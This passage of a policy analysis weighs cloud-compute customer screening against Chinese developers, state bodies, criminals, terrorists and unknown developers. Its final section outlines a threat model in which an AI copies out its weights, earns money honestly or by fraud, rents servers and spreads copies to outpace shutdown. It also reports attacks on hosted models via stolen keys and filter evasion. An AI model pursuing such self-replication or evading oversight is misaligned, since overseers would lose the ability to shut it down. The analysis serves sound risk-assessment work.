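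A cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Cunningham estimates that the main training run for Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming Moonshot used as much data as Meituan did. If this estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek owns enough compute to train a model close to the frontier without renting chips abroad.

This independence limits DeepSeek's scale. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's hardware limited it to models that use around 10 billion parameters at a time, while the largest models elsewhere may use hundreds of billions. Tencent's contract with Oracle alone covers about five times as many chips as DeepSeek's entire stock, measured in H100 equivalents. DeepSeek plans to catch up by installing at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans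 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek may wait some time for its order.

Companies may train at home because a foreign provider can revoke access. Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia showed that this danger is real. A company that owns its chips can keep using them whatever the US government decides. But this was probably not DeepSeek's original motive. High-Flyer was buying chips and building data centers before the United States restricted the chips, when it had much less reason to fear losing access. Liang says he is spending money on Huawei's chips to support a Chinese hardware industry. Ownership also protects only the chips a company already has, and DeepSeek still has to get new ones from smugglers or from Huawei, which needs foreign memory.

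### State bodies in the procurement records

State-linked organizations rent cloud compute, and some have tried to use American clouds. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven such organizations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services (reprinted by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*). Four of the eleven named Amazon Web Services, and all four reached it through Chinese intermediaries.

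The best-known case is Shenzhen University, which spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to A100s and H100s. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would pay for one eight-chip server for about two months. In that time, the university could have performed around 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/6,000 of the Californian threshold.

Several of the others wanted finished models instead of chips. ThePrint, which carries Reuters' list, reports that a state-backed center for chip-design software spent 600,000 yuan on an AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Data Center Dynamics' *State-linked Chinese entities use AWS for access to high-end chips* also names a carmaker and a communications college among the eleven, so "state-linked" isn't limited to military entities.

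A much larger tender came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which wanted to rent 500 servers, each with eight A100s. Those 4,000 chips equal about 1,260 H100e, well above the limit in the November 2026 rule. If they were all on one fast network, they could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run in about 70 days. The operator of a computing center in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used. The United States added USTC to the Entity List the following month, partly for its role in China's nuclear program, so a provider that checked the list when the contract began would not have found USTC on it.

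*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the Shenzhen case to argue for screening. It points out that the deal came to light only because journalists combed through procurement documents. That is a good argument that the US government lacked a systematic way to find such deals. But AWS's customer was the intermediary, and the account was far too small to be covered by a scheme with a high threshold. To find the deal, Amazon would have had to investigate its resellers' customers, down to accounts worth a few thousand dollars a month.

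By 2026 the known purchases were mostly from Chinese suppliers. Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 records from that year for the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, had bought two H200s for its management school. It had also signed five contracts to rent Nvidia chips from Chinese companies. Its cybersecurity school rented servers with eight H200s each for seven months to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error). Another institute wanted at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

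If each H200 contract covered only one server, as the prices suggest, all these chips together come to about 30 H100e, or 4 percent of what the November 2026 rule allows. The H200 rentals began in January, the same month the US government started allowing sales of the chip to China, so those chips almost certainly did not arrive under the new policy. The records contain little information about where the servers are, so it is unclear whether the United States has any leverage over their owners.

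Other searches have found a similar pattern of small purchases. C4ADS (2024), a research group working with The New York Times, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified twelve state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. In November 2026 CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying such chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

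All of this evidence comes from organizations that published their own purchases. A secret weapons program is unlikely to publish a tender naming a banned chip. The documents show that some universities with military ties rent small amounts of compute, but they can't rule out a large classified cluster.

### What a military would use the compute for

Military AI can mean searching satellite images, translating intercepted messages, finding flaws in an enemy's software, steering drones or simulating a missile in flight. Most of this work is running a model or adapting one to specialized data. Much of it uses small models that don't need frontier-scale compute, and a physics simulation may use no AI model at all. Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts fit this description, though they are evidence from only one university.

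ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino roughly guessed that government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial uses in China together take 45,000 H100e running continuously, out of 237,000 for all inference. This is the number he is least confident in across his estimate, because military use of AI leaves "essentially no public trace." He also assumed that five state and military-adjacent organizations train their own models. Even if the military uses several times more compute than he guessed, China could supply it with chips it already has.

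A military can also avoid the expense of training a model from scratch by downloading one that a commercial developer has released. Kimi K3, at about 2.8 terabytes, would fit in the memory of three servers with eight H200s each. Running it for thousands of analysts would take many more chips, but Huawei's chips lag least at this kind of work.

A military might still want to train its own frontier model, perhaps because it worries that a commercial model has hidden behaviors or because it wants to train one on secret material from the start. If progress in AI became decisive for military power, a government might also take over the country's best AI developers and pool their chips. The Chinese government could then use ByteDance's and Alibaba's domestic clusters, but a foreign provider could shut off the clusters those companies rent from it.

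Secrecy gives an intelligence agency a strong reason to own the hardware it uses. A foreign cloud provider can tell that a large run is under way even if it cannot see the data, and its government can demand the provider's records or order a shutdown. For an ordinary company, that exposure is a commercial nuisance, which can easily be worth accepting to save a year of construction, but an intelligence agency has much more to lose.

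Some of the preparation could still happen abroad. A commercial developer could train a general model in Johor, and the military could then adapt it on secret data in its own data center. The provider in Johor would see a well-known technology company doing its usual work.

### Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Gulf

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The remaining 18 percent is divided among Europe, Japan, the Gulf, the Southeast Asian data centers that serve Chinese companies, and others. Russia, Iran and North Korea therefore probably own very little, although customs data could miss smuggled chips.

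This makes the second premise more plausible for these three countries than for China. If one of them wanted to train a frontier model, it would probably have to use somebody else's chips. The November 2026 rule covers companies from all three countries, since each country is under an American arms embargo. But a Chinese provider might be willing to serve them, and they can download the same open-weight models as everyone else.

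The Gulf states matter more as providers of rented compute than as renters. Chinese technology companies were expanding their use of data centers in the Middle East in late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Even a Gulf government that owns its cluster outright may be within reach of oversight, because the American export licenses it needs for new chips can require customer screening.

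### Owning some and renting the rest

A company that owns a cluster still needs to rent compute if its cluster is too small. China has about 2 million H100 equivalents at home, using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips instead of ChinaTalk's lower estimate, and Chinese companies still rent roughly another million abroad. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. A Chinese company trying to compete with OpenAI therefore has good reason to rent whatever compute it can.

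For commercial developers, the skeptics' objection limits the second premise but doesn't refute it. Screening could affect the roughly one-third of Chinese compute that companies rent abroad, though current evidence suggests it would affect almost none of DeepSeek's.

For military-linked bodies, the objection is partly wrong about the facts but mostly right about the result. Northwestern Polytechnical does rent chips, but from Chinese suppliers, which are probably beyond the US government's reach, and in quantities far too small for frontier training. Egan and Heim's proposal to refuse large amounts of compute to organizations on the Entity List would have stopped none of its known contracts.

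A rule based on where a company has its headquarters, like the one of November 2026, restricts the commercial developers instead. It can hold back China's military only indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models the military can download. How much it slows them depends partly on memory chips. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory after 2026, losing access to foreign clouds will hurt Chinese developers more. If smugglers bring in enough foreign memory, or Washington licenses many more H200s, those developers can do more of their training in China.

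## Terrorists and criminals who may need no frontier training

Terrorist groups and criminal gangs have no national chip industry behind them, so one that wanted to train a frontier model would almost certainly have to rent the chips. The second premise therefore fits these groups better than it fits China. The first premise is the problem, because a gang that wants to break into hospital computers can use a model that somebody else has trained, and it has several ways of getting one.

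### Cheaper routes to a dangerous capability

The easiest way to use AI without training a model is to pay for one hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A subscription costs at most a few hundred dollars a month, and heavier users pay by the token. But the company can see a criminal's requests, refuse them and close the account.

Someone who wants privacy can download an open-weight model, and the developer then can't see what they ask or take the model back. Small models run on a gaming PC. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models' performance within a year or less. The biggest models need more hardware. Kimi K3 needs three H200 servers, which would cost $1,440 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour.

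Fine-tuning adds little to the cost. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens, roughly the text of 10,000 books, therefore takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Renting enough chips to do this in a day, 18 H100s, costs about $1,000. A clumsy team might spend ten times as much on failed attempts and idle chips, but it would still use less than a ten-thousandth of California's compute threshold.

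In biology, a group could also train a specialized model from scratch. Google DeepMind used only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. Later biological models took much more compute. ESM3, a protein-design model that the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released with Nvidia in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule.

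| Route | Training compute, FLOP | Chip cost at $2.50 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Use a hosted model | None | None; subscription or usage fees |
| Run a downloaded Kimi K3 | None | $1,440 a day |
| Fine-tune a large open-weight model | 6 × 10^20 | $1,000 |
| Train a model like AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | $5,000 |
| Train a model like ESM3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| Train a model like Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
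| Train a general model at the Californian threshold | 10^26 | $175 million |
| Train the largest model of late 2026, if the old trend held | 4 × 10^27 | $7 billion |

The two large biological models in this table are the strongest case for screening. Both exceed the biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP in President Biden's order, and the Arc Institute and Nvidia trained Evo 2 on more than 2,000 H100s in Amazon's cloud. A provider could notice a job of that size, but a patient customer could do the same training in about 12 weeks on 760 H100s, which is just under the limit in the November 2026 rule.

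Most people who want Evo 2 do not need to repeat its training, because they can download it for free. As a precaution, the developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so someone especially interested in those viruses might want to train a different model. That person would need a few million dollars, good machine-learning engineers, and biologists to use the results in a laboratory, since a model can propose a DNA sequence but cannot grow anything.

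### What criminals have been using

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish reports on people who misuse AI. The most detailed recent one, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved hosted Claude models, and none involved the strongest, Fable and Mythos.

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and stole records of donors and members. The month-long campaign relied entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program send requests to a hosted model. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, also switched to their victims' keys when they found them.

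A thief with a stolen key gets computing for free, and the activity appears under the rightful owner's name. Screening by compute providers can't do much about this, since even Anthropic sees only an ordinary business that has already verified its identity.

One ShinyHunters affiliate used a big cloud directly, downloading 1.8 million Android apps on ten Amazon servers and searching them for passwords that programmers had left inside. If the customer was foreign, this is the kind of account the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule was written for, but the work needed no AI chips and would fall far below any training threshold.

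Another criminal, a Russian speaker who had previously robbed hotel-booking sites, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of getting into an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed. The actor apparently preferred stealing access to a frontier model over training one. The same actor had software that opened accounts in bulk and passed automated identity checks. The actor also ran fake verification pages that captured real people's verified sessions. The accounts were for exchanges and marketplaces, but criminals could use similar methods against cloud companies that verify customers online.

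Google's investigators also study break-ins from the victims' side, so they sometimes find uses of AI that don't involve Google's models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that criminals had planned a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and had very probably used AI to find and exploit the flaw. Google doesn't believe they used its Gemini model. In September, according to CyberInsider, Google described an attacker who built and launched a large credential theft in less than six hours.

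By November, Google was announcing an "era of autonomous attacks." The company had found a criminal's system on an exposed server, Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. The system examined software updates to see which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that lacked those updates. The methods were mostly old. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said attackers were still going after known flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale."

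OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a more mundane case, a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. A romance scammer who can switch to another chatbot would have little reason to train a model.

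At least one small group did rent a machine for training. Anthropic found a team in Russia, probably freelancers, that was developing a swarm of attack drones. The team used Claude to write the software and rented a GPU server to train models, including one that classified targets in combat footage. Anthropic doesn't give the machine's size, but image classifiers of this kind usually need a few chips at most. A check that began at 760 H100s, let alone at 10^26 FLOP, would almost certainly have missed the rental. The large training projects Anthropic describes belong to Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba, which it accuses of training their models on Claude's answers.

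Companies can report only the misuse they notice, which is mostly misuse of their own products. Anthropic would receive no data from a criminal running a downloaded model on a home computer, or from a group that had quietly trained its own. Companies also choose striking cases to report. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, far more than it has described in detail. The reports are therefore good evidence of what ordinary AI-assisted crime looks like, but weak evidence on whether some rare group has trained a large model.

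### Biology in the threat reports

The five biology cases in Anthropic's report concern working scientists, not terrorists. Their research could help make either medicines or weapons, and several of them worked in state-supported programs. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm. They were all in places where the company doesn't offer Claude, so they used resellers, relays and other disguises to reach it.

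One reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters did not stop it because the application proposed weakening a virus, which is a normal part of vaccine research. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad in such work, and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose institutions it can verify.

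That is also customer screening, but the company that runs the model does it and can compare a virologist's stated university affiliation with the requests that person makes.

### A trial with 153 novices

A common worry about AI and terrorism is that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a competent biologist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

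The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

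The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group usually did a little better on individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, but even this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

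Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main measure. The 95 percent interval runs from AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as participants without AI to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

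Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong answers when participants needed a specific DNA sequence or material.

A later model could well fix that last problem, so the result is much less reassuring about the end of 2026 than about mid-2025. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say the same of its current ones. We also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from an expert assistant. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues gave everybody a fully equipped laboratory, which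 a terrorist would have to find or build without attracting attention.

Whether later models help novices more hardly matters for cloud screening. Novices would get any extra help from a hosted or downloaded model, without renting a training cluster. If later models don't help more, novices are still limited by their laboratory skill, which screening cloud customers doesn't affect. The exception would be a model so specialized in biology that no company offers anything like it.

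### How far behind the free models are

A terrorist who can't get past the filters on a closed model (one available only through its developer) may settle for an open-weight model. Several groups have estimated how far behind open-weight models are by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open-weight ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
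|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI based its four-month figure on an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models from the previous November and February. In AISI's earlier evaluations, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on an online forum, found a longer lag on tests with secret questions. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate, though every estimate is under a year.

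The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates GLM-5.2's overall ability at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in Hong and colleagues' trial of novices, so somebody repeating the trial today could use a free model that is probably better than the commercial ones used then. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refuses fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison.

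Epoch AI has also tested what such a model can do for a hacker with little money. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next version, analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, it produced a working attack on the unfixed browser for roughly $1,000 each. The criminal system that Google found on the exposed server exploited the same sort of delay.

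A lag of several months still gives software companies time to find and fix flaws with the strongest closed models before everybody else can download something equally good. CAISI considers GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But a terrorist group may not care about being months behind, because making a known pathogen doesn't get harder when other people's models improve.

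As with China's military, screening could affect terrorists indirectly by slowing the companies whose models they download, but Z.ai's progress is discouraging. The United States put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, under its former name, Zhipu, so Egan and Heim's plan would have barred it from renting frontier-scale compute from American clouds without a license. It has since released the open-weight models that lead these comparisons in hacking. According to Anthropic, Z.ai also collected training material by sending Claude more than three million requests in 17 days, so it had another way to catch up besides getting chips.

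### A rich group might train its own

Supporters of screening can reply that some terrorists have been rich. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to over $1 billion. Much of it came from members' donations and from businesses such as computer shops. A group that rich could pay $175 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but not $7 billion for one of the largest.

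Aum mostly spent its money on people, buildings and equipment. It recruited young scientists, including a chemist and a virologist with university training, and bought supplies through front companies. Its chemists made sarin, which others had invented decades earlier. The cult built a factory to make it by the ton, but the factory never worked as planned, and the batch used in the subway was impure because members had made it in a hurry. Aum also tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax several times in the early 1990s, but is not known to have hurt anyone with either, partly because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain.

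A modern Aum with a good AI model might avoid some of those mistakes, so the history is less reassuring than it first appears. But it could get that help for the price of a subscription or a few servers. Training its own model would cost hundreds of times as much and require a team of engineers, any of whom could report it to the police. The original Aum's weapons program ran for about five years, so a wait of six or even ten months for a better free model would be short by comparison.

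But Aum spent freely. It bought a military-style helicopter in Russia and a sheep station in Australia, and tried to mass-produce rifles. A cult like that might train a model out of grandiosity, or because its leader wanted an AI that shared his beliefs. The high-threshold check that Egan and Heim designed would have a reasonable chance of catching it, because an unfamiliar company spending $175 million of unclear origin on far more compute than its business needs matches several of their warning signs.

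A provider would have learned less from identity alone, because Aum was a legally recognized religious organization in Japan from 1989 and its companies were real businesses with customers. In 1993, Australian customs officers caught members bringing in mislabeled chemicals and a court fined two of them, but officials didn't understand the significance of the names they had, and the cult kept working there.

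### Yesterday's frontier gets cheaper

Training runs are also getting cheaper, which could eventually put them within reach of groups much poorer than Aum. Chips do more computation per dollar each year, and better training methods get more ability out of each FLOP. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of these gains in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Under the "access effect," more people can afford to reach a given level of ability. Under the "performance effect," people who could already afford it get a more capable model for the same money, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover new dangerous abilities first.

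In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. The table applies that rate to an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP, assuming constant chip prices, to estimate roughly how quickly the access effect could work.

| Years later | FLOP needed | Chip cost | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
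| 0 | 10^26 | $175 million | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | $62 million | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $22 million | 16 months |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | $8 million | 6 months |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10^23 | $1 million | 3 weeks |

The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, so three years might cut the requirement by a factor of anywhere from 6 to nearly 150. In the middle case, a group with $8 million could train the model after three years, on a cluster too small for the November 2026 rule and with less than half the compute in Europe's threshold. Cheaper training therefore makes the second premise more plausible for poor groups, because they could afford to rent, but it also means a check with a fixed threshold would miss them.

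Few terrorists or criminals would rent chips to train an old model, because doing so makes sense only if nobody has released one like it. If open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year, anyone can download a model with a given ability two years before the cost of training one falls to $8 million. That could change if governments persuaded companies to stop publishing the most dangerous models. Training a model once costs had fallen would then become the main way around the restriction, and governments would have a much better reason to watch small rentals.

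### Why not lower the threshold?

A government could start checking customers at the level where such groups might rent, say one eight-chip server for a month, which costs about $15,000. But customers at that level also include start-ups, university laboratories, film studios, hospitals and people fine-tuning chatbots for businesses. Terrorists would be very rare among them, so even a good check would mostly flag legitimate customers.

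Suppose a check flags 80 percent of dangerous customers and 1 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for two invented sets of customers.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 200,000 | 50 |
| Dangerous customers | 20 | 1 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 16 | 0.8 |
| Harmless but flagged | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a flagged customer is dangerous | 0.8% | 62% |

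The last row shows the share of flagged customers who are dangerous. At the low threshold, that is 16 out of 2,016, so 125 harmless customers are flagged for each dangerous one. The check is equally accurate in both columns, but the columns differ in how common dangerous customers are, which statisticians call the base rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, a very demanding standard, would still leave about 12 harmless customers flagged for each dangerous one.

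At ten hours each, ten full-time investigators could get through 2,000 false alarms in a year, and a government might think that worthwhile to stop 16 serious plots. However, the assumed 80 percent detection rate is far too high. A frontier training run stands out by its size, but chip-hours don't show whether a customer is fine-tuning a model to write phishing emails or marketing emails. If the check caught 4 of the 20 dangerous customers, the chance that a flagged customer was dangerous would drop to 0.2 percent.

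An investigator might not learn much in ten hours either. They could establish that a customer is a registered company in Lyon with a valid credit card and one busy server, but they would need the customer's code or data to learn what the server was doing. A 1-in-500 suspicion is a weak basis for asking a judge to order the customer to hand those over.

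## Unknown developers and AI agents that might rent for themselves

Screening could be most useful against actors that nobody is watching, such as a developer that rents enough chips to train a frontier model without any government knowing it exists, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and pays for its own servers. Because neither would own chips, officials might first learn of either one from a cloud provider's report.

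### An early warning

Egan and Heim argue that screening could warn a government of sudden advances in AI. More training compute usually produces a more capable model, and a developer has to get the compute before it can train the model. The provider therefore sees a sign of the new capability before anyone outside the developer can test it. Officials could use that time to ask the developer about its safety plans and prepare for what the model might do.

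A cloud provider's report might give months of warning before a model is released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Microsoft, which supplied the chips, could have reported an exceptionally large job at least seven months before the release.

The warning could come even earlier, because developers also need compute for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times as much compute as its final training run. If a start-up plans a final run of 10^26 FLOP and first uses twice that on experiments, its total passes 10^26 before the final run begins. Egan and Heim also suggest alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The start-up could hide its experiments by spreading them over several providers, but it would normally do the final run on one well-connected cluster, and that run alone reaches the threshold.

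Egan and Heim also expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which would make the important ones easy to identify. Later models have not fit that prediction well. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3 is 2.4 × 10^25. Both were close to the best models of their time, but neither would have set off even the 50 percent alert at a threshold of 10^26. Egan and Heim's starting point, the compute used for GPT-4, was lower and might have caught K3. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, and these models suggest that it would sometimes have to be lowered.

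### Could a large developer stay unknown?

A final run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $175 million in chip rental. Egan and Heim's multiplier of two to four suggests a whole project might cost $350 million to $700 million. Few people can pay that themselves. An American start-up that raises money privately normally files a short public notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of first selling shares, giving its executives' names and the amount. A rich owner can fund a developer without outside investors, as the hedge fund High-Flyer did when it paid for DeepSeek's chips.

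A small team can use frontier-scale compute. In August 2024 the American coding start-up Magic said it had 23 people and 8,000 H100s. Those chips could have passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks. But experienced researchers are scarce, and their former colleagues tend to notice when several leave for the same unnamed company.

The chips are harder to hide if the developer builds its own data center. A cluster of 29,000 H100s draws around 40 megawatts, which requires a power contract, a large building and often a planning application. A developer that rents doesn't have to arrange any of these, which hides it from satellites, utilities and local reporters, but not from the provider, whose sales staff would have negotiated the contract.

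The best argument for screening unknown developers is that cloud companies already have information about them that the government lacks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) wrote in June that American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government. The November 2026 rule changes this mainly for customers headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. A new company in Delaware or Dubai could still rent a frontier-scale cluster without any government official learning of it.

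In practice, new developers have usually announced themselves.

| Start-up | Provider | How the rental became public |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | CoreWeave | The company announced a planned cluster of 22,000 H100s in June 2023, along with $1.3 billion of funding |
| Mistral AI | CoreWeave and a public supercomputer in Italy | The company thanked both in the 2023 paper on its first model |
| xAI | Oracle | Oracle's chairman mentioned the contract later in 2023 |
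| Magic | Google | The company announced it in August 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Google | Google announced it in April 2025 |

CoreWeave, which supplied two of the five, was then a little-known neocloud. It had good reason to advertise such customers, and the start-ups wanted to impress investors and recruits. Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, and newspapers reported the filing about five weeks later, before he had announced the company.

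Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, is the most secretive of the five. Its founders announced the company in June 2024 and said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. People in the field knew its name within a day, but Google didn't disclose that it was supplying the company with chips until ten months later, and the public didn't learn how many.

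The press may therefore reveal that a developer exists long before outsiders know how much compute it has. Financial reports don't reliably provide that information either. American and international accounting rules require a company to disclose that one customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Nscale could therefore warn investors about its dependence on a few customers without mentioning ByteDance.

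A list of known developers can't show whether another one stayed hidden. A hidden developer would have to do without ordinary investors, public recruiting and customers, which makes it unlikely as a business. It is more plausible as a front for a government or a very rich person with a private purpose. Screening would be useful against either if it checked the source of the company's money as well as its registration papers.

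### The surprises so far

No wholly unknown developer has appeared with a frontier model in the public record since 2023. The developers that did surprise people were companies that officials could have looked up.

DeepSeek caused the biggest shock. In January 2025 its R1 model performed so well that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek had been releasing models openly since November 2023, and a low-priced model it released in May 2024 had already set off a price war in China. It trained on its owner's chips, so cloud providers had nothing to report, and governments would have had more warning from reading DeepSeek's papers.

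Meituan surprised people in a different way, since few expected a food-delivery company to train a large model. It used Chinese chips, and any provider involved was probably in China, so American screening wouldn't have given a warning either.

Moonshot fits the argument best because it rented at least some of its chips. A White House official made his allegations about servers in Thailand only after Kimi K3 was out, which suggests that the government learned about the servers late or chose to keep quiet. If a Thai provider had reported a large cluster of GB300s and named the user, officials might have known months earlier that a strong model was coming. However, Moonshot was already one of China's best-known AI start-ups. Officials would have learned from the report when to expect its next model and how large it might be. Reports about the chips Moonshot got through Alibaba might have named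 only Alibaba.

These cases support a narrower argument than the one about an unknown company. Screening could give useful notice of a known company's next model if the company rents from a provider within reach and the threshold is low enough. Neither DeepSeek nor Meituan rented from such a provider.

### An AI system that pays for its own servers

METR's analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how AI systems might spread outside human control. First, someone steals or publishes a capable model's parameters, or the model copies them out itself. The model then earns money as an agent, honestly or through fraud. It spends the money on computing power to run more copies, and spreads them over hidden clusters so that the authorities can't shut them all down.

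METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. This conclusion applied to future models that could do all of those things reliably, and METR didn't claim that any 2024 model could.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the scenario to two conditions. The agent's expected income must at least cover its running costs, including computing, payment fees and failed attempts. The agent must also start new copies faster than people shut down the old ones. An agent that meets only the first condition still depends on one host or account, and closing that account stops it however much money it has.

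A made-up example shows how screening could affect the second condition. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average and survives for 20. The population grows by about 5 percent a day and doubles in two weeks. If identity checks slow the agent so that each copy needs 30 days to start another, copies disappear faster than they are replaced, and the population halves in about six weeks. The checks can do this without stopping every attempt. They would be much less effective if the agent could open many accounts at once or break into other people's computers.

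Income is a serious problem for the agent too. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running Kimi K3 on three rented servers costs around $10,000 a week, fifty times as much. A smaller model may cost a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, which the blog's earnings could just about cover. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, but some of the tests they relied on used 2025 systems, which were much weaker than the agents available now.

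### What has happened and what is conjecture

Parts of this scenario have occurred separately, but there is no confirmed case of an AI system going through all of it.

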